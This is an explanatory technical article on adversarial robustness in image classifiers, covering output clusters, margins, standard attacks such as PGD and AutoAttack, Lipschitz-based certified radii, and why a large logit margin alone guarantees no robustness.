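# Output clusters, margins and adversarial robustness in classifiers

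## Adversarial perturbations and clusters in a classifier's output

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier, for example, takes in a photograph and returns "cat", "ship" or "truck". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network assign an image to a different class. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to return the same class despite such changes.

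A network computes a score for each class before choosing one. The scores for an input are the coordinates of a point, and in a well-trained network, points from the same class tend to cluster. Several methods for improving or measuring a classifier's robustness are based on the idea that tight clusters far apart in the output make the predicted class hard to change, although an attacker changes the input.

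### From pixels to a predicted class

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. One network that Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* sorts images of this size into ten classes. Its convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns, and two further layers reduce the 3,072 numbers to 256. These 256 numbers are the image's features, and the space of all possible lists of 256 features is the feature space.

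The last step before the scores is linear. For each class *k* the network holds a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it computes

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where *h* is the feature vector. The result $z_k$ is the logit of class *k*, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

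where *K* is the number of classes. With only three classes, cat, dog and ship, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the same class always has the highest logit. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, as Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*: logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same three probabilities.

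Training usually adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Many attacks try to raise the same loss.

### Clusters on the simplex and in logit space

The probabilities a classifier assigns to an image are never negative and sum to one, so they lie in a shape called the probability simplex. For two classes the simplex is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. For ten classes it has ten corners and nine dimensions, because nine of the probabilities determine the tenth.

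At each corner, one class has probability 1 and the others have 0, so the corners are the certain predictions. At the centre of the ten-class simplex, every class has probability 0.1. Any two corners are √2 (about 1.41) apart, which is the largest distance between any two points of the simplex. Softmax outputs can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it.

When a network is confident and usually right, most of its outputs for cat images are close to the cat corner. Outputs for images it classifies less confidently are farther away. For example, an output of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog is near the middle of the edge between the cat and dog corners. The boundary between cat and dog is the set of points where the two classes tie for the highest probability. The closest boundary point to the cat corner is the midpoint of that edge, about 0.71 away.

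Logit space is unbounded and has no corners. A cat cluster there is a set of vectors whose cat logit is the largest, and it can be wide even when the matching cluster of probability vectors is tiny. For example, the logit vectors (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) are 10 apart, but their probability vectors are only about 0.0001 apart, both almost at the same corner of the probability simplex. "Output space" can mean either space, so writers need to specify which one they mean when they describe a cluster's size.

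Two quantities describe clusters in logit, probability or feature space. Intra-class spread is the average distance of a class's vectors from their centre. Inter-class distance is the distance between the centres of different classes, or from each centre to the overall centre. If a ten-class network put every output exactly on a corner of the probability simplex, with a different corner for each class, the spread would be 0 and each class centre would lie about 0.95 from the overall centre.

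### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is a list of numbers, written δ, that an attacker adds to the pixels of an image *x*. It is adversarial if the network classifies *x* correctly and *x* + δ incorrectly, δ is no larger than an allowed size ε, and *x* + δ is still a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular class.

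Researchers mostly measure the size of δ with one of three norms:

- The l0 norm counts how many pixels change.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.

In a grey image of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, changing the first to 0.5 and the second to 0.2 gives δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), which has an l0 size of 2, an l2 size of 0.5 and an l-infinity size of 0.4. Adding 0.25 to every pixel also has an l2 size of 0.5, but its l0 size is 4 and its l-infinity size is 0.25. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 could make the uniform change but not the two-pixel one. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

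Limits under different norms are also hard to compare at a glance. A common l-infinity limit for small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps on a pixel's 256-level brightness scale. If all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image move by that amount, the change has an l2 norm of about 1.74.

Small changes of this sort are harmful because an attacker chooses them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations chosen by an optimisation procedure, with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation, brought accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that starts from a linear score. Suppose the score has *n* weights of average size *m*, and the attacker moves each pixel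 value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then shifts by ε × *m* × *n*. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 9.6, although each pixel value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random changes mostly cancel out in the same sum.

### The image collections

Five public datasets recur in research on output separation.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes |
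|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32, colour | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects and scenes | 32 × 32, colour | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | A reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 |

The customary limits on perturbation size differ between datasets, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing both the dataset and the limit. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, so people can still read a digit after a large change to every pixel. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness metric based on clusters, allows l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

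### The attacks

An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial perturbations. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel so that the loss rises fastest. A black-box attacker either works from the network's outputs alone, which may be all the probabilities or just the predicted class, or attacks a substitute network and reuses the adversarial examples found there. Reuse can work because adversarial examples often transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that some examples made for one network also fooled others, even networks trained on different images. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign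 about the evaluation.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It raises or lowers every pixel by ε, whichever increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

where *J* is the loss and *y* the correct class. With ε = 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, and its average confidence in those answers was 97.6%. Many of these outputs must have landed close to a wrong corner of the simplex.

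Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image. If a step goes beyond that distance, the attack projects the perturbed image back into the allowed region. Under an l-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.

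The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, which steadies the direction of the search. Dong, Liao and colleagues designed it to produce adversarial examples that transfer to other networks (*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, 2017). On ImageNet, examples built on one network fooled a second network 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without it.

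The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier output a target class. It minimises the size of δ plus a constant times a penalty, which reaches zero once the target class has the highest logit. A binary search finds a suitable constant.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an older optimisation method that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. It makes two versions of the image, one with a small random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the network's scores for them. Averaging over many patterns estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone.

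*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The attack changes the colour of a randomly placed square in an image and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival shrinks. It can therefore expose gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist nearby but the network's gradients don't help find them.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. It contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a white-box attack called FAB that searches for the nearest point where the prediction changes, and Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. In all but two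 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it has since become a standard test.

### Output margin and input margin

The output margin of an image is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. For the image with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2 in logits and 0.73 in probabilities. Computing it takes only one run of the network.

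The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class:

$$d_{in}(x) = \min \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that } x + \delta \text{ and } x \text{ receive different classes}$$

The input margin is measured as a change in pixel values under a chosen norm, and it is the quantity that matters for robustness. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) describes computing it exactly as intractable for deep networks. Attacks can only give an upper bound. An adversarial example of size 0.02 proves that the input margin is at most 0.02, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would have succeeded. If output margins reliably indicated input margins, a single run of the network could replace a long search for adversarial examples.

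For the last layer, the conversion is exact. In feature space, as Ngnawé and colleagues set out, the l2 distance from an image's feature vector to the boundary between classes *i* and *j* is

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}$$

If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space is the logit margin divided by a constant. The distance in pixel space is harder to determine because it also depends on the earlier layers. The largest factor by which those layers can magnify the distance between two inputs is their Lipschitz constant. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a larger logit margin does not necessarily come with a larger input margin.

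*RDI* makes the intuitive claim that when classes are compact and well separated in feature space, each sample lies farther from the decision boundary, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to the input to push it across. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020) gives a similar reason for training a network so that its boundaries run through the gaps between clusters.

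Suppose a network places every cat image near the cat corner of the simplex and every dog image near the dog corner. To make the network classify a cat as a dog, an attacker has to move the output out of the cat cluster and more than halfway across the gap. A small change to the image should move the output only a little, so the attacker should need a large change. Tighter clusters and a wider gap should increase the change required.

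## From a gap between clusters to a guaranteed radius

The intuition that a small change to an image moves the output only a little needs a number behind it. The Lipschitz constant supplies one. A function *f* is Lipschitz with constant *L* if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

With *L* = 2, two images that differ by 0.5 cannot have outputs more than 1 apart. Any number above 2 would also satisfy the inequality, so "the" Lipschitz constant usually means the smallest such number. A guarantee can use any valid upper bound, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. The constant depends on the norm and on whether the outputs are logits or probabilities.

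The predicted class cannot satisfy the inequality, because it jumps from one class to another at the boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz. We therefore have to work out how far the scores must move before the class changes.

### Two centres and a nearest-centre rule

Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the class whose centre is closest to the image's output. Two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, are a distance *D* apart, and the output for image *x* is within *r* of its own centre μ₁.

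If a perturbation δ changes the class, the new output is at least as close to μ₂ as to μ₁. Its distances to the two centres add up to at least *D*, because the straight line is the shortest route between them. Its distance to μ₁ is therefore at least *D*/2. The original output was within *r* of μ₁, so the output has moved by at least *D*/2 − *r*. The Lipschitz condition allows it to move by at most *L*‖δ‖, which gives

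$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{D/2 - r}{L}$$

No smaller perturbation can change the class, so the right-hand side is a certified radius whenever *r* is less than *D*/2.

With *D* = 10 and *r* = 1, the output has to move at least 4. For the same clusters, the certified radius is 2 if *L* = 2 but only 0.04 if *L* = 100. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an l2 radius of 2 covers every l-infinity change of 8/255, since those changes have an l2 size of at most 1.74. A radius of 0.04 does not cover a change of one brightness step in every colour value.

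This formula assumes that the output sits on the side of its cluster nearest the other centre. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, use the output's actual distances to both centres and obtain the radius

$$\frac{\|f(x) - \mu_2\|^2 - \|f(x) - \mu_1\|^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|}$$

With *D* = 10 and *L* = 2, an output 1 from its own centre, towards the other centre, gives a guaranteed radius of (81 − 1)/40 = 2, as before. The radius is 2.5 if the output is 1 to the side of its centre, and 3 if it is 1 directly away from the other centre.

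For more than two classes, Alfarra and colleagues compare the two centres closest to the output. This can overstate the radius. For example, if an output is at 0 on a line and the class centres are at 1, 3 and −3.1, the two closest centres are at 1 and 3, and the boundary between them is 2 away. But the boundary between 1 and −3.1 is only 1.05 away. A safe calculation pairs the closest centre with each of the others, finds the radius for each pair and keeps the smallest.

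*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies the same step to networks that compare an image's features with prototypes, which are representative points in feature space. If the features can move by ε without a change of class, the image can move by ε/*L*. Without a bound on *L*, the radius in feature space does not guarantee any robustness to changes in the image.

### The gap between two scores

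Most classifiers choose the class with the highest score instead of the nearest centre, so the quantity that matters is the output margin *m*. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if the map from pixels to logits has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most *L*, the certified radius is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The square root of 2 comes from the shortest way to close a gap between two logits. For example, the logits (6, 2, 1) have a margin of 4. Lowering the first logit by 4 produces a tie and moves the output a distance of 4. Lowering the first by 2 and raising the second by 2 also produces a tie, at (4, 4, 1), but moves the output only √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. Splitting the change equally always gives the shortest distance, which is *m*/√2 for a margin of *m*. A tie between the first and third classes would require a distance of at least 5/√2, about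 3.54, so the nearest tie is with the runner-up.

With *L* = 1, the certified radius for this image is therefore about 2.83. With *L* = 10 it is 0.283.

A perturbation larger than the certified radius may still fail to change the predicted class. A perturbation of exactly 2.83 would succeed only if it lowered one logit and raised the other by equal amounts, and the network magnified the change at its maximum rate. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, call this kind of bound pessimistic because it allows for some output changes that no permitted input change can produce.

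Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. If the layers before it have a constant of $L_h$, the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rival classes *i*, of

$$\frac{z_c - z_i}{L_h\,\|w_c - w_i\|_2}$$

where *c* is the predicted class. This is the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, divided by the most that the earlier layers can magnify a change. It is never worse than multiplying $L_h$ by a bound for the whole last layer, and it is the version they used in their experiments.

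### Other norms

The l*p* norm of a vector is the *p*-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power *p*. If $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant with this norm applied to both inputs and outputs, the certified radius is

$$\frac{m}{2^{\,1-1/p}\,L_p}$$

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) proves the general case. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive it from Hölder's inequality, which limits how much a vector of a given size can change the difference between two of its entries. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, write the same radius as a constant times *m*/*L*, where the constant is 1/2 for the l-infinity norm.

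| Norm | Divisor | Radius for logits (6, 2, 1) if the constant is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 4 |
| l2 | √2 | 2.83 |
| l-infinity | 2 | 2 |

Under the l-infinity norm, a movement of 2 can close a gap of 4, because every logit can move by the full amount at once. The top score falls by 2 while the runner-up rises by 2. Under the l1 norm, closing the same gap takes a movement of 4, because the movements of the two logits are added together. A network generally has a different Lipschitz constant for each norm, so the rows are not a ranking of attacks.

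An l2 certificate also gives an l-infinity certificate, though often a small one. Changing each of an input's *n* numbers by ε moves the input an l2 distance of ε√*n*, so an l2 radius of *R* covers l-infinity changes up to *R*/√*n*. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so their l-infinity radius is the l2 radius divided by 28.

### From layer bounds to certificates

Szegedy and colleagues had already bounded networks' Lipschitz constants layer by layer in 2013. A linear layer can stretch a distance by at most a factor equal to the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network. For example, if one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six.

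For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds for the eight layers with weights that ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 793,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. With a constant that large, a logit margin of 10 would guarantee an l2 radius of only about 0.000009. The product is usually much too high because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that large bounds don't prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds can rule them out. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training but did not derive a radius for individual images.

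Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, supplied the first such radius. They looked at the predicted class's lead over each rival and asked how fast that lead could change near the image. Let $G_j(R)$ be the largest l2 size of the gradient of $f_c - f_j$ anywhere within a distance *R* of *x*. The class cannot change if

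$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{G_j(R)}\right\}$$

On the straight path from *x* to *x* + δ, the lead over class *j* shrinks by at most $G_j(R)$ times the path's length. The gradient bound only holds within distance *R* of *x*, so the guaranteed radius cannot exceed *R*. One can try different values of *R* and keep the largest radius.

Suppose the lead over the only rival is 4. If the gradient is at most 2 within a distance of 1, dividing the lead by the gradient bound gives 2, but the guarantee is only 1 because the bound covers only that distance. If the gradient is at most 2.5 within a distance of 1.6, the guarantee is 1.6. Extending the distance to 3 might include a region where the gradient reaches 8, and the guarantee would fall to 0.5.

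The theorem also covers other norms, with the gradient measured in the dual norm (l1 for l-infinity attacks, for instance). For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the guarantee equals the true input margin if pixel values are unrestricted.

Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local gradients because an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant depends entirely on those transitions, even for an image far from any of them. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer, the radius guaranteed by the global constant averaged 13% to 24% of the local one on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 69% on MNIST, depending on how they had regularised the network. They expected global constants to be too coarse for deep networks. But their local method needs an upper bound on the gradient throughout a region, and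 they derived one only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer.

Tsuzuku and colleagues went back to a global Lipschitz constant, *L*, and trained the network to make that constant useful. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, adds √2 *cL* to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, where *c* is the radius the developer wants. If the logits are (6, 2, 1) and *L* = 1, setting *c* = 2 changes them to about (6, 4.83, 3.83), and the correct class still has the highest logit. Setting *c* = 3 changes them to about (6, 6.24, 5.24), which puts the second class ahead. Training can improve the result by widening the margin or by lowering *L*. If *c* is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same output.

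On an ordinary MNIST network, they estimated that the computed bound was about 40 times the true global constant, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was only about 1.4 times the true constant and the median certified radius was 1.02. That radius is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 that an attack had needed to fool the ordinary network. Much of the looseness in global bounds evidently came from training networks without regard for the constant.

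The gains were smaller on a 16-layer network for SVHN. Lipschitz-margin training certified a radius of 0.029 for more than half of the test images, and accuracy on unaltered images was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary weight decay. Against Carlini-Wagner perturbations of size 0.5, accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for weight decay. This shows resistance far beyond the certified radius, but no proof guarantees it. Later designs fix each layer's Lipschitz constant in advance.

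### The cap on probability gaps

The margin certificate also works in probability space, if *L* is the constant of the map from pixels to probabilities. Logit margins can grow without limit, but the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The l2 radius is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a gap of 1, a certified radius of 0.5 needs a probability-space constant of at most about 1.41. Softmax gaps are always below 1, so the actual limit is slightly lower. With a gap of 0.9, it is about 1.27. Covering every l-infinity change of up to 8/255 on a 32-by-32 colour image would require a constant of at most about 0.41, again assuming a gap of 1.

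The cluster version has the same limit. The corners of the simplex can serve as the cluster centres, because the class with the highest probability is the one with the nearest corner. Even an output exactly on its corner is only about 0.71 from a boundary. Once outputs are close to the corners, tightening the clusters further barely increases the certified radius. Raising the gap from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the radius by about 4%, while halving the constant doubles it.

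*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2 in every l*p* norm, where many earlier papers had assumed 1. If the logits have a constant of *L*, the probabilities therefore have a constant of at most *L*/2. Softmax changes fastest when two classes are nearly tied and the others have almost no probability. Near such a tie, moving the two logits in opposite directions moves the two probabilities about half as far.

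For the image with logits of (6, 2, 1), the probabilities are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, and the gap between the top two is 0.958. With *L* = 1 in logit space, the Lipschitz constant in probability space is at most 0.5, so the probability gap certifies a radius of about 1.35. The logit margin certified a radius of 2.83 for the same image and network. This conversion can never certify a larger radius than the logit margin does, because the gap between the top two probabilities is at most half the gap between their logits. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore leave softmax out of the calculation. Bounding the probability map directly could still give a constant smaller than *L*/2.

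### The premises

The guarantee holds only if all of the following are true.

- **The constant is a valid upper bound.** It has to hold for every input the attacker could reach. CLEVER, a method that estimates local constants from sampled gradients, often gives tighter figures, but Luo and colleagues note that it does not provide a formal certificate.
- **The margin and the constant belong to the same output.** Dividing the logit margin of 4 by √2 times the probability-space constant of 0.5 would give a radius of 5.66, twice what the proof supports. The classifier must also use the decision rule that the proof assumes, whether nearest centre or highest score.
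- **The figures describe the image in question.** In the cluster version, *r* limits the distance between this image's output and its centre. Intra-class spread can be small even when an outlier lies beyond *D*/2.
- **The attacker stays within the stated norm and radius.** Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel may look harmless but have a large l2 size, in which case the certificate does not cover it.
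- **The original prediction is correct.** Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes stability only. If a network confidently calls a cat a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will also call slightly altered copies a dog.
- **The computer's arithmetic matches the proof.** Computers round numbers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with tiny weights, although the smallest change could alter that network's prediction at some inputs. Exact arithmetic in the certifier fixes that error, but the network itself still rounds when it runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a formally verified certifier for this reason, and developed a method that accounts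 for the rounding.

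## Why a large gap alone guarantees nothing

The certificates divide an output margin by a Lipschitz constant. For most trained networks, nobody knows a useful value for that constant. Without one, the decision boundary could be right next to the image even when the margin is very large.

### Rescaling the logits

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and a linear score *s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* has length 1. Class A gets the logit *s*/2 and class B gets −*s*/2, so the logit margin in favour of A is *s*. For an input on A's side of the boundary, *s* is also the l2 distance to the boundary, because *w* has length 1. Such an input at distance 0.1 therefore has a logit margin of 0.1, and softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.525.

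Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the margin to 10 and the probability to about 0.99995, but the distance to the boundary is still 0.1. Xu and colleagues define the boundary as the set of inputs where the logit margin is zero, and a margin of zero stays zero when multiplied by 100. The original and scaled classifiers give every input the same class, so any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

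| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Probability of class A | Gap between the probabilities | Lipschitz constant of the logit margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 100 | 0.1 |

The margin and its Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor, so the margin divided by the constant is 0.1 in every row. A certified radius based on probabilities shrinks as the outputs become more confident, although the true distance stays the same. The gap between the two probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 in the first row and 50 in the last, which gives certified radii of about 0.1 and 0.02.

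A similar trade-off applies to nonlinear networks. Suppose every output lies exactly on its class centre, the two centres are *D* apart, and the closest pair of images from different classes is *d* apart. The output must change by *D* over an input distance of *d*, so the Lipschitz constant *L* is at least *D*/*d*. With no spread, the nearest-centre certificate is a radius of *D*/(2*L*), so it cannot exceed *d*/2. This limit does not depend on *D*, because widening the gap raises the minimum *L* in proportion.

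Ordinary training favours larger logits. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss without moving the boundary. For the input in the example, the loss falls from 0.644 to 0.00005. Khromov and Singh (2023, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*) tracked networks during training on MNIST1D, a small dataset modelled on MNIST. In a network with hidden layers of 256 units, the largest gradient at any training example grew 63-fold, and the product of the layer norms grew 66-fold. They suggest that cross-entropy may be responsible, because minimising it fully would require infinitely large weights. But they saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, so cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation.

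Normalising the logits can remove their scale. *MixedNUTS* (2024), a paper on combining classifiers, does this by subtracting the logits' mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1) both have a margin of 0.1, but after normalisation the margins are about 1.22 and 0.07. This makes margins comparable between networks with different logit scales, but it does not convert them into pixel distances. In the two-class example, the normalised margin is 2 for every input off the boundary, whether the input is 0.1 or 10 away.

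*Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) proposes comparing the change in the margin under attack with the original margin. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio is more informative than the margin because it also depends on the network's sensitivity, which cannot be measured from the outputs for unaltered images.

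### How softmax tightens the clusters

Because softmax saturates once one logit is far ahead, clusters can look tight when the inputs are no farther from the boundary than before.

Suppose the inputs of class A lie between 0.1 and 0.3 from the boundary, and those of class B at the same distances on the other side. With the original logits, the probability vectors form two short segments near the middle of the simplex, each about 0.07 long and about 0.07 apart. Multiplying the logits by 100 shrinks each segment to about 0.00006, moves it to a corner, and widens the gap to about 1.41, almost the largest distance the simplex allows.

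In logit space, the clusters' lengths and the gap between them both grow from 0.14 to 14, so their ratio doesn't change. A measure of separation that divides spread by distance would therefore improve hugely in probability space and not at all in logit space, even though the two classifiers have the same boundary.

After the rescaling, the probabilities change mostly within a narrow band around the boundary. With the original logits, the probability of class A rises from 1% to 99% over a distance of about 9.2. With the rescaled logits, it does so over about 0.09, or 0.046 on each side. The input at distance 0.1 is outside this band. If an attacker moves it halfway to the boundary, the probability of class A only drops to about 0.993, so the output stays close to its corner even though half of the input margin is gone. Gradients of the probabilities nearly vanish outside the band, which can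 make some attacks fail.

### A margin of 10.2 and a distance of 0.07

Brau and colleagues plotted the logit margin around a CIFAR-10 image for two trained classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a 56-layer network with shortcuts between layers) and a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. One axis of each plot is the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the image, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it.

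The ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a logit margin of only about 0.34 by the margin formula. The ResNet-56's margin was about 30 times as large, but its boundary was less than a third as far away as the other network's certified radius. The actual difference in distance may be larger, because 0.07 is an upper limit on the ResNet-56's distance to the boundary and 0.24 is a lower limit on the other network's.

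If the ResNet-56 had also been 1-Lipschitz, a margin of 10.2 would have guaranteed a radius of about 7.2. But its margin fell by an average of about 146 for each unit of distance, and at that rate a margin of 10.2 reaches zero at a distance of about 0.07. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in the image, alters each by about a third of one brightness step. A radius of 0.24 covers a change of one full step in all of them.

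The plots show that a large margin in a trained network can disappear over a tiny distance. They cover only one image, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Points between and beside the images

Intra-class spread and inter-class distance usually describe a network's outputs for unaltered images. They put no limit on its outputs for the altered images an attacker submits.

Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 1 unit apart. Two networks both give the cat a score of 5 and the dog a score of −5, where a positive score means "cat". On the straight line from the cat to the dog, the first network's score falls steadily and reaches zero halfway. The second network's score falls to zero within the first 0.01 and then declines slowly to −5. Both networks have the same output gap, but the cat's input margin in the second is at most 0.01. The second network's slope over that initial drop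 is 500, compared with 10 in the first network.

An image's nearest adversarial input may also lie in a direction that doesn't lead towards another class. Suppose a network gives a score of 5 to a cat image and everything around it, except in a narrow notch. In one direction, the score starts to fall 0.01 from the image, reaches −5 at 0.02 and returns to 5 at 0.03, so it first crosses zero only 0.015 from the image. Three ReLU units are enough to build such a notch. If no image in the dataset falls inside it, adding the notch leaves the spread, the distance between centres and the accuracy on unaltered images unchanged.

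Khromov and Singh measured the gradients of trained networks away from their training data. They trained a small classifier on three overlapping classes of points in a square. The largest gradient at any training point was 135.8, and the largest in a dense sample of a million points from the whole square was 144.2. The steepest changes occurred near the decision boundary. For an ImageNet network, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients and measured the gradients at a million weighted averages of those images. These gradients were larger than at ordinary images, but less than twice as large.

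These networks were therefore not much steeper between their training examples than at them. This makes broad, steep regions between images less likely, but weighted averages could easily miss a narrow one. It also does little to support an argument from clusters, because cluster statistics do not include gradients either at the images or between them.

### Averages and the closest example

Even if a network's Lipschitz constant *L* is known, a smaller average spread does not mean every image is safer. Suppose the centres of two classes are at 0 and 10 on a line, so the boundary is at 5. The first class has ten images, and *L* = 2.

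Before training, five of the outputs are at −2 and five are at 2, so their average distance from the centre is 2. After training, nine are at −0.5 and one is at 4.5. The centre is still 0, the average distance has fallen to 0.9, and the average squared distance has fallen from 4 to 2.25. But the distance from the boundary to the closest output has also fallen, from 3 to 0.5, so the smallest certified radius drops from 1.5 to 0.25.

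The average certified radius is 2.5 before and after, but whether the network has become more robust depends on the size of the attack. The share of images with a certified radius of at least 1 falls from 100% to 90%, while the share with a radius of at least 2 rises from 50% to 90%. Certified accuracy is also an average over images, but it scores each image by the most harmful perturbation within the limit. Average spread does not account for the limit or the direction in which an output has moved.

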